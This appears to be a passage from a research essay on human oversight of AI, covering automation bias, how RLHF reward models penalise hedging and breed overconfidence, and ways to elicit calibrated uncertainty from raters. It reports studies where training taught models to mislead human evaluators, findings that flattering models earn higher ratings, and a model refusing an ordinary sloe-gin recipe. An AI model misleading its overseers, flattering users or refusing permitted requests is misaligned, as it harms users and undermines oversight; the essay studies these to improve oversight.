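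*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which radiology residents, who are physicians training in the specialty, saw wrong estimates of cancer risk from a language model. The estimates made the residents' decisions about what to do next less accurate, but did not significantly reduce how often they chose the right BI-RADS category. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the residents still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

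The residents' knowledge therefore protected their reading of the image more than their decision about the patient. They may have doubted themselves once a mistake would have consequences. They may also have been cautious, since ordering an unnecessary test can seem safer than ignoring a warning of high risk. Either way, a hospital that tested only whether staff could still read images correctly would miss the problem.

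*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the hope that radiologists and AI systems would catch each other's mistakes. This is because radiologists can rely on AI too much or too little. Expertise gives radiologists grounds for rejecting bad suggestions, but it can also lead overconfident radiologists to reject good ones.

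### Just outside one's field

Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that experts overrely on AI especially when a task resembles their own work without quite being part of it. They give the example of an experienced software developer who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer knows more than a beginner, but may not know which parts of that knowledge don't apply to the new language.

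Suppose a developer who has always worked in Python reviews an agent's JavaScript code for a billing system. One line sorts a list of charges to find the largest. The equivalent line in Python would sort them numerically, but JavaScript's sort command treats numbers as text by default, so it puts 100 before 20. The line looks correct to her because it would be correct in Python. Testing it with charges of 20, 30 and 40 wouldn't reveal the error, because those numbers end up in the same order either way.

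Her experience still helps her tell whether the code charges customers twice or stores their card details carelessly, because these errors look much the same in any language. But if she finds several such errors, she may conclude that her review is thorough and trust the parts she cannot judge. A complete novice, who knows she cannot check the code, might ask someone else to review it.

If 10 of every 100 functions in each language contain an error, and the developer catches 80% of errors in Python but only 40% in JavaScript, she will approve two faulty Python functions and six faulty JavaScript ones. Unless she realises that her JavaScript reviews are less effective, she will be equally confident in both sets.

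About half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported that reviewing agent-written code can be difficult even in a familiar language. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that describes developers who use agents as "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix. A reviewer has to reconstruct the reasons for each part of the code, which a developer who wrote it herself would remember.

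This evidence consists largely of developers' own accounts and is weaker than the evidence on radiologists. A comparable experiment would plant errors in agent-written code and ask developers to review it in both a familiar and an unfamiliar programming language. It should record their confidence as well as the errors they catch, because a developer who knows she can't review the code well can ask for help.

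Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who learn a task with an agent doing most of the work may never acquire the knowledge they would need to supervise it. An organisation could then have reviewers who have spent years approving an agent's code but have written little themselves. The radiology experiments measured experience gained by reading scans, so they don't show whether years of approving an AI's work would offer the same protection.

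## What happens to AI models trained on these judgements?

Developers train AI models on paid raters' choices, so an error that a rater misses can affect a model's answers to everyone, not just one company, as a missed error in its billing code would. If raters prefer confident answers, training pushes the model towards confidence whether or not its answers are right.

Researchers have found that reward models are biased against hedging and that AI models express more confidence after training. It is uncertain how strongly this affects current models, partly because raters are not the only source of reward and common benchmarks also encourage guessing.

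### From a comparison to a behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, and usually fine-tune it on example answers. The next stage is often *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

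The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Arena also uses to rank AI models. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two outputs have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the output with the higher reward is 73% if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

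Suppose 69% of raters prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance, roughly the share of choices that Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues observed. The reward model fits these choices best with a gap of

ln(0.69 / 0.31) ≈ 0.80

in favour of the falsehood. As with Arena votes, nothing in the data marks the winner as false.

Training can turn this mild preference into near-certain behaviour, because it favours answers with higher rewards and the falsehood's reward is always 0.80 higher. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In theory, full training multiplies the model's original odds of giving the falsehood rather than the admission by e^(0.80 / penalty weight). If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it would give the falsehood 69% of the time with a penalty weight of 1. With a weight of 0.1, the odds would be about 3,000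 to 1 in favour of the falsehood.

The model may also guess correctly, and raters usually like correct answers. Suppose 90% of them prefer a correct answer to an admission of ignorance, which is a gap of 2.2. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p × 2.2 + (1 − p) × 0.80

more than an admission. This is positive even when the guess has no chance of being right. If raters checked the answers and 90% of them preferred the admission to the falsehood, the 0.80 would become −2.2, and guessing would pay only when p was above 50%. Raters who catch falsehoods can therefore teach a model when to abstain, which means declining to answer.

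### What reward models learn about hedging

The example is hypothetical, but *Relying on the Unreliable* tested a real reward model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, on questions about capital cities, with responses that used 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" −1.86. For a plain answer and a hedged answer with these average scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time.

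The raters' bias against hedging was much weaker than the reward model's. In the datasets behind this reward model, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If they chose the hedged text in about 45% of these comparisons, the gap would be about 0.2, compared with the reward model's 5.9. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because raters saw full answers that differed in many ways, but they suggest a reward model can penalise hedges far more heavily than raters do.

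Raters did not favour expressions of certainty either. These appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. A model can still sound sure without them, since people in the same paper's trivia task relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on expressions of certainty.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence. They gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even when the test set marked that answer as the worse of a pair.

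Datasets for training reward models generally don't include such confidence scores, so the bias probably did not come from direct examples. The reward models may have generalised from raters' reactions to confident prose, but Leng and colleagues did not trace the bias's origin. No study seems to have measured raters' need for closure and then tested how it affects a reward model trained on their judgements, so that link remains an inference.

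### Before and after training

If reward models penalise hedging, AI models trained on their scores should hedge less. *Relying on the Unreliable* found this pattern in older models. Base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned only on example answers still hedged more often than it expressed certainty, which suggests the change came from the RLHF stage.

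Leng and colleagues found a similar change when they asked models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On a set of common-sense questions, the ratings varied widely before preference training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards. This happened with both standard RLHF and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

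A model's internal probabilities can also become less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but afterwards the match was weaker. Kalai and colleagues explain that next-word prediction favours calibration, because a model that systematically gives some kinds of text too much or too little probability could predict better by correcting this. Reinforcement learning has a different goal and need not preserve the match.

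Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that RLHF makes answers more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when raters gave the two models' answers equal quality scores. But the two were built on different base models, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, using another method. Llama 2 was also cautious at times. When asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about style, it warned that this might be illegal and gave no recipe.

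*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether overseers become worse at spotting errors, which none of these comparisons shows. In the study, 35 people had 3 minutes to judge answers about a long passage, and 10 students had 10 minutes to judge computer programs. Llama-2-7B wrote the answers and DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

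| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with an automatic substitute for raters | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased the share of outputs that were correct. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. The programming result comes from training on an automatic reward that resembled the students' judgements, not on preference data. All the models were small by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors.

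Preference data can reward flattery as well as confidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared people who discussed a personal conflict with a *sycophantic* AI model, one that flatters users or agrees too readily, with people who used a less agreeable one. People who used the sycophantic model rated its responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. Training a model on such ratings, or on how often users came back, would reward flattery. Removing the bias against hedging would not solve this, because an answer can flatter a user and still express doubt.

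### Benchmarks that reward guessing

A model's false statements originate in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word and raters are not yet involved. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that this stage produces errors even when the training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage that answer.

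One review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may still score lower than an answer with minor errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that two of the other nine, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice tests that do not include "I don't know" as an option.

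Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and makes 36 errors. A developer who chooses between two versions of the model by accuracy will pick the one that guesses, even if no human rater has seen either version.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns

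p − 3 × (1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 75%. The model that guesses would now score 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, while the one that abstains would still score 60.

Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the question. A wrong guess may be harmless in a pub quiz but could be dangerous when someone asks how many people a lift can safely carry. But users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model that does well on a benchmark that states the penalty for wrong answers may still guess too often when a tenant asks about her deposit.

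### Changing the reward

Developers can also change what they reward during training. Leng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, they retrained the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score:

new reward = score + 2 × (score − average score) × (confidence − 0.5).

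The reward model scores each answer without its stated confidence, and the average comes from recent answers. With an average of 2, an answer that scores 3 would receive a reward of 3.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 2.2 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 1 would receive 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for answers that the reward model scores above average.

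Both methods improved calibration in versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B across six sets of questions, without a general loss of accuracy. On a set of school maths problems, retraining the reward model reduced Llama's expected calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard RLHF and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

These methods save work because nobody has to supply correct answers, but they use the reward model's scores as a substitute for the truth. If raters regularly prefer a persuasive falsehood, the reward model may score it above average, and the adjusted reward would then encourage the AI model to state it with high confidence.

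*Verifiable rewards* avoid this problem by checking an answer against something other than a rater's opinion, such as an answer key for a maths problem or tests for a program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness, the models became more accurate, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the flawed rewards.

But a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else still favours guessing, for the same reason as an accuracy benchmark. To reward calibration, a developer could ask the model for its confidence and subtract

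(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average, while stating 100% costs 0.40. No other figure costs less than 60%. This works only where someone or something can establish the correct answer, which is often possible in arithmetic but harder for advice about a relationship or a legal dispute.

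AI graders can judge more kinds of answer than an automatic test can, and they don't tire as paid raters do, but they make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues examined several benchmarks that use language models as graders, and warn that these graders may sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct. An AI grader trained on human preferences may also share the raters' biases. Leng and colleagues tested reward models, which are graders of this kind, and found that they gave higher scores to responses that stated more confidence, even when the answers were identical.

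Preference training also has benefits. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback have all reduced some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can often recognise a familiar myth, so their choices can teach a model to avoid it, but they are less likely to notice an invented detail such as a made-up birthday.

### Has the pressure weakened?

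Some newer models decline to answer some questions instead of guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. When both models are told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate.

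A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, would give the wrong impression if it listed only accuracy for a model trained on these judgements. Readers also need the model's error and abstention rates, and they need to know how confident it was in its answers so they can judge its calibration.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested four leading models of late 2025. The first three columns in the table describe their ordinary answers. For the last two columns, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the article's scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

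| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on almost none, but Gemini answered far more of them correctly and made slightly fewer errors. The consistency check reduced errors in all four models, by about two thirds in three of them. It also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have left it out.

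All four models remained overconfident when the instructions stated a penalty for wrong answers. They abstained more as the penalty rose, and each scored better with a stated penalty of 1 point than with the same penalty unstated. But without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so it would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3 points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 75%, but fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were correct.

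Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison between models. Their questions were also obscure, so the error rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. Developers have since released successors to all four models, but at least one later model showed a similar pattern. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached a record 57% accuracy on the AA-Omniscience knowledge benchmark in April 2026, but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten when it did not know the right one. These figures are second-hand, so we treat them with some caution.

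These results show that overconfidence persists, but not how much of it comes from raters. Next-word prediction, preference data and the pursuit of high benchmark scores could all contribute, and testing a finished model does not separate their effects. To isolate the raters' influence, researchers would need to train copies of a current model on sets of preference data that differ only in how raters treated hedges. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

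Even if developers make models better calibrated, users may take time to adjust. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people decided over 50 rounds whether to rely on an AI agent's answers, and learned after each round whether they had been right. When the agent's wording always matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Over the last 30 rounds, the agent's wording matched its accuracy again, but this group made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group, which saw five hesitant correct answers instead, made the right choice 98% of the time in those later rounds. The groups were again small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to filter out careless participants. Still, the results suggest that early overconfidence can make people worse at using an AI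 system's hedges, even after those hedges become reliable.

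## How can overseers be brought to report their uncertainty accurately?

Preference data often records a rater's choice between AI answers in the same way whether the rater slightly prefers one or is very confident that it is better. If developers knew how sure each rater was, they could give uncertain choices less weight in training and send those answers to a specialist.

Overseers can report useful probabilities if they know exactly what they are estimating and regularly find out how accurate they were. Paying them for accuracy may also help. But explaining the payments in detail can distort the reports, and most payment schemes require someone to establish which answers were right.

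### From yes or no to a probability

Suppose two raters click "yes" to approve the same explanation of how a blood-pressure drug works, but one thinks it has a 55% chance of being correct and the other 95%. An "I can't tell" button would capture some of the doubt, though raters would differ in how unsure they must be before they press it.

Probabilities can record differences in confidence, as long as all raters estimate the same thing. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A rater could honestly report 95% or 60%, depending on whether she is judging a typical claim or the whole answer. The rating form should therefore specify the statement she is judging, such as "This answer contains no error that could harm a patient."

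People also use 50% in two ways. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that it often means "I have no idea" rather than an even chance. A separate box for "I have no basis for judging this" would help distinguish the two.

Overseers could write "probably" instead of a number, but readers would disagree about how likely that means, as they do when an AI system hedges. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, had about two dozen NATO officers translate such words into numbers. According to *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), the officers agreed on some words and differed widely on others, although they were used to reading intelligence reports.

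In a much larger online quiz by Adam Kucharski, more than 5,000 people put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "realistic possibility" (Thimons, 2026, *Tidy Tuesday*). People interpret some phrases, such as "might happen", very differently (Kucharski, 2026, *CAPphrase*). Kucharski removed extreme responses, partly because some people may have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", a mistake that a hurried overseer could also make.

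The typical meaning of a phrase is more stable than individual people's interpretations of it. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) measured 18 expressions in three ways and got very similar results. A developer could therefore estimate what a large group of overseers means by "likely", but not what one overseer means.

A better list of probability phrases can reduce the confusion. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) divided the probability scale into four ranges and matched each with a phrase, based on evidence about how people understand the words. Their list communicated uncertainty about climate science better than the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An overseer who can type a number doesn't need such a list, but it could help her explain her doubts in writing.

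### Asking for a range

Some estimates are best given as a range. If a manager asks how many answers in a batch of 100 are wrong, an overseer could reply that she is 90% sure the number is between 5 and 15. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so the true number falls outside them more than 10% of the time.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tried to correct overprecision by showing people every possible outcome, divided into intervals. People gave each interval a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. The researchers then calculated a 90% range from these answers.

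In their first experiment, 103 people predicted the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. The 90% ranges they stated directly contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, compared with 88% for the ranges calculated from intervals. In the second experiment, 116 people predicted the temperature in Washington, and the figures were 29% and 74%. The predictions covered only a few days' weather, so one unusually warm day could have changed many people's results at once. The calculated ranges were no better centred on the actual temperature.

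Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, pointed out another possible explanation for these results, that the method might widen the ranges without making people less sure. Someone who sees nine intervals may feel obliged to put a little probability in most of them, even those she considers impossible. To test this, they had participants make a prediction, asked some of them to fill in the intervals, and then measured everyone's confidence with the same questions.

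In ten preregistered studies of predictions about American football games and other people's preferences, filling in the intervals usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons had expected the intervals to lower confidence, as earlier research suggested. They suggest that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They also failed to reproduce Haran and colleagues' finding that people who had used the intervals later gave wider ranges in the usual format.

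Both sets of results could be right, because a person can give a sensible range and still be too sure of her best guess. A manager who needs a range for the number of errors can reasonably use the intervals, but shouldn't expect them to make an overconfident overseer more cautious.

### Soft labels and graded preferences

Probabilities can also improve training data. A *soft label* gives each possible answer a probability, while a "hard" label names only one answer. If every annotator is 51% sure that a blurred picture shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows a car, they will all choose "truck", and collecting hard labels from more annotators won't reveal their doubt.

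In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) collected soft labels from 248 people for 1,000 small images, most of which earlier annotators had found ambiguous. Each person chose the most likely of ten categories and gave it a probability. They could add a second choice, and they ticked any categories the image definitely did not show. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "car" 20%, the researchers divided the remaining 10% among the categories the person hadn't ruled out.

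They then trained image-recognition models on these soft labels. With about six annotators per image, the models performed about as well as those trained on hard labels from about 51 annotators per image. Their calibration error was 0.203, compared with 0.201 for the 51-annotator models and 0.277 for models trained on a single hard label per image. Soft labels helped most with only one or two annotators per image.

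Soft labels required fewer annotators but more total time. A soft label took a median of 32 seconds and a hard label 1.8, so six soft labels took 192 seconds per image and 51 hard labels about 92. Soft labels therefore make most sense when suitable annotators are scarce, as specialists often are. The difference in time may also be proportionally smaller for AI answers, because an overseer who has spent five minutes reading an answer needs little extra time to enter a number.

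A blurred picture of a truck is ambiguous to everyone, so a model can learn something about the picture from people's doubts. But a false claim about a drug isn't ambiguous in this way, and if all six raters believe it because it is worded confidently, averaging their answers will produce a confident wrong label.

Developers who collect comparisons can ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta had raters grade their chosen answer from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. It then trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when raters reported a larger difference.

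Raters may choose the lowest grade either because they think two answers are equally good or because they don't know which is right. If one answer says a drug is safe in pregnancy and the other says it isn't, one is much better than the other, even if the rater is only 60% sure which is correct. A form could ask separately how much better one answer is and how likely a specialist would be to agree.

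The Bradley–Terry formula can directly use a rater's stated probability that output A is better than output B. A probability of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, and 95% to a gap of 2.94. If the rater only clicked "A", the reward model would receive the same training label in both cases.

### Rewarding an honest number

An overseer who wants to look competent may report 95% when she believes 70%. A *proper scoring rule* discourages this, because she can expect the best score only by reporting what she believes. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, the same squared penalty that can reward calibration in AI models. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts:

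penalty = (reported probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is again 1 or 0. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected penalty is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

The table compares this with a penalty equal to the plain distance between the report and the outcome.

| Report, when she believes 70% | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
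| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, an overseer minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her confidence honestly. A company that used absolute error instead would reward her for exaggerating, because her expected penalty would be lowest if she claimed to be certain.

The expected Brier penalty has two parts:

belief × (1 − belief) + (report − belief)².

She can reduce the first part only by learning more about the answer, so the rule also rewards useful checking. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, which is small for small distortions. Reporting 80% instead of 70% adds only 0.01.

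### When explaining the reward backfires

People who dislike risk may report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe, to avoid a very bad score. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* presents a method designed to solve this problem. In a common version, a person can win only a fixed prize, and the chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier penalty. Honest reporting gives them the best chance of winning, however they feel about risk.

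*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether students respond to this rule as the theory predicts. The researchers told the students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report it for a chance to win $8. Because the students knew the right number, the researchers could tell when a report was false.

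In a group that could see how each report would affect their chances of winning, 41.5% of reports were false. In a group told only that an accurate report gave the best chance, 21.7% were false. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates of false reports were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the first group's false reports tended to lean towards 50%.

The numbers on the screen are part of the reason. When the urn is 80% likely to be red, a student who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if it is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because the urn is much less likely to be blue, but giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks attractive. When students had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, false reports fell to 32.5%, though this drop could be due to chance.

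*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the same data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. The reanalysis makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it included no new participants. Repeating a known probability is also simpler than judging an AI answer, which requires people to form a belief first.

If the payment rule pulls overseers' reports away from their beliefs, the reports could look well calibrated even when the beliefs are not. Suppose overseers believe, on average, that 90% of the answers are correct, when only 75% are. If the payment rule leads them to report 75%, the measured calibration gap disappears, but they still believe that 90% are correct.

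A company can avoid much of the problem by truthfully telling overseers that honest reports give them the best chance of a bonus, and by offering the formula to anyone who asks. Danz and colleagues did this with the group that saw no figures, and only one of its 60 members asked for the formula.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The Brier score requires a known outcome, but no one can establish one for many AI outputs, such as advice on whether to leave a job. *Peer-based scoring* instead compares overseers' reports with each other.

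The simplest version pays people for agreeing, which can penalize them for the most useful reports. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that an answer is wrong but expects 80% of her colleagues to approve it. If she earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she has an 80% chance of getting it if she approves the answer and a 20% chance if she rejects it.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, reduces this problem. Each person gives a verdict and predicts how many others will give each verdict. People earn more for a verdict that is more common than the group predicted.

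Suppose 30 of 100 overseers call an answer misleading, although everyone had predicted 15. The verdict "misleading" then earns

ln(30 / 15) ≈ 0.69,

while "fine" earns ln(70 / 85) ≈ −0.19. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the other verdicts.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who finds an answer misleading will expect that view to be more common than someone who finds the answer fine would. She should therefore expect "misleading" to be more common than the group predicts, so reporting it is her best choice. In Prelec's theory, this holds if there are many respondents with similar background beliefs and the others are honest too. Overseers who agree on their answers beforehand could defeat the method.

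Even when the method works, it rewards overseers for reporting honestly, whether or not they are right. If a confident tone convinces most overseers, they can all report honestly and still be wrong. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed in 2017 that choosing the verdict that is more popular than people predicted can produce fewer errors than a majority vote. This works best when a few people know the truth and know that most others don't. A group of overseers without specialists may include no such people.

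### Practice, feedback and contrary reasons

In a 1980 study of calibration training by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The training helped somewhat with several related tasks but not at all with two others. This suggests that short training is enough, but that an organisation should repeat it when overseers move to a different kind of material.

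The same year, Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people choose an answer to a question and then write down a reason for it, a reason against it, or both. Only writing a reason against the chosen answer improved people's confidence judgements, presumably because they already had reasons for their choice in mind.

Larger experiments followed in forecasting tournaments, where participants estimated the chances of political and economic events. In 2014, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that a short training in probability improved both calibration and the ability to separate events that happened from those that did not. Welton Chang and colleagues later analyzed four years of data and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. These forecasters had volunteered and could update their estimates as news came in, so an overseer who judges an answer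 once, under a quota, may benefit less.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested similar methods for people who receive AI advice. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one of the studies, 241 people worked without AI, in four groups:

- One group considered which details might favour the opposite prediction and why they might be wrong.
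- Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction.
- A third first made 20 practice predictions, learning after each whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. They also saw charts comparing their confidence with their accuracy.
- The last group had no help.

Considering contrary reasons and receiving feedback both improved calibration, but betting did not. All three methods made predictions more accurate. People who considered contrary reasons found the task more demanding, which matters for an overseer with 100 answers to review. The group without help had the worst calibration, but it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and contrary-reasons groups rated theirs. A manager therefore can't identify poorly calibrated overseers by asking them whether their confidence is appropriate.

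Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins may have been worth too little to motivate people, since 200 of them were worth $1. The bets also rewarded exaggeration. A winning bet paid as much as a losing one cost, so the expected gain was

coins bet × (2 × belief − 1).

Anyone more than 50% sure would do best by betting all 10 coins, so the bet gave people little reason to distinguish between 60% and 95% confidence.

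In the final study, 117 people first made their own predictions and then saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Those who had received the feedback training were better calibrated before they saw the AI's advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever prediction had the higher confidence. They rejected fewer correct suggestions but did not accept fewer wrong ones, and their final decisions were more accurate.

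The training may also have taught people about incomes, because it gave them 20 extra examples with the right answers. The AI was wrong in only about five of the 20 main cases, so the study might have missed a modest reduction in overreliance. Still, the results show that an overseer can become better calibrated about her own judgement yet still accept the AI's errors.

### AI advice changes people's confidence

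Training may also lose some of its effect once people read an AI's answer. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. Without an AI's answer, participants were right 66% of the time and 70% confident on average, so they were overconfident by only 4 points.

In a second experiment, people answered first and could then revise their answers, either on their own or after seeing an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Seeing an AI answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised confidence by more. The calibration gap grew by 4.2 points among people who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the model's stated confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

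The effect was concentrated among people who had been unsure. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their calibration gap by 14.1 points. People who were already confident barely changed. The AI's less confident answers, with stated confidence of 80% to 90%, made people more overconfident without making them more accurate. In GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in stated confidence was associated with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, so readers should have been more wary of an answer marked "85% sure" than they were.

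Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a similar rise in a writing task. They asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and randomly assigned some to receive advice written by GPT-4. Those who received it ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves.

The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice. People who chose to see the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Some of their extra confidence may have been reasonable, since more detail can make a plan better and an event plan has no single correct answer.

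Overseers should therefore practise on AI answers as well as on questions they answer alone. Recording confidence at several points also helps. Recchia and colleagues recorded it before the AI's answer, after it and after research. A manager can then see whether an overseer's confidence rose because she checked the answer or merely because she read it.

### Will overseers admit doubt?

An overseer may know that she is unsure and still hide it. Suppose she earns $1 minus her Brier penalty (in dollars) for each answer. If she is 70% confident but reports 90%, she loses an average of only 4 cents compared with reporting 70%. If reports below 80% lead to an awkward conversation with her manager, she will give up the 4 cents to avoid it. If her manager blames her only for errors she misses, she may instead report doubt about everything.

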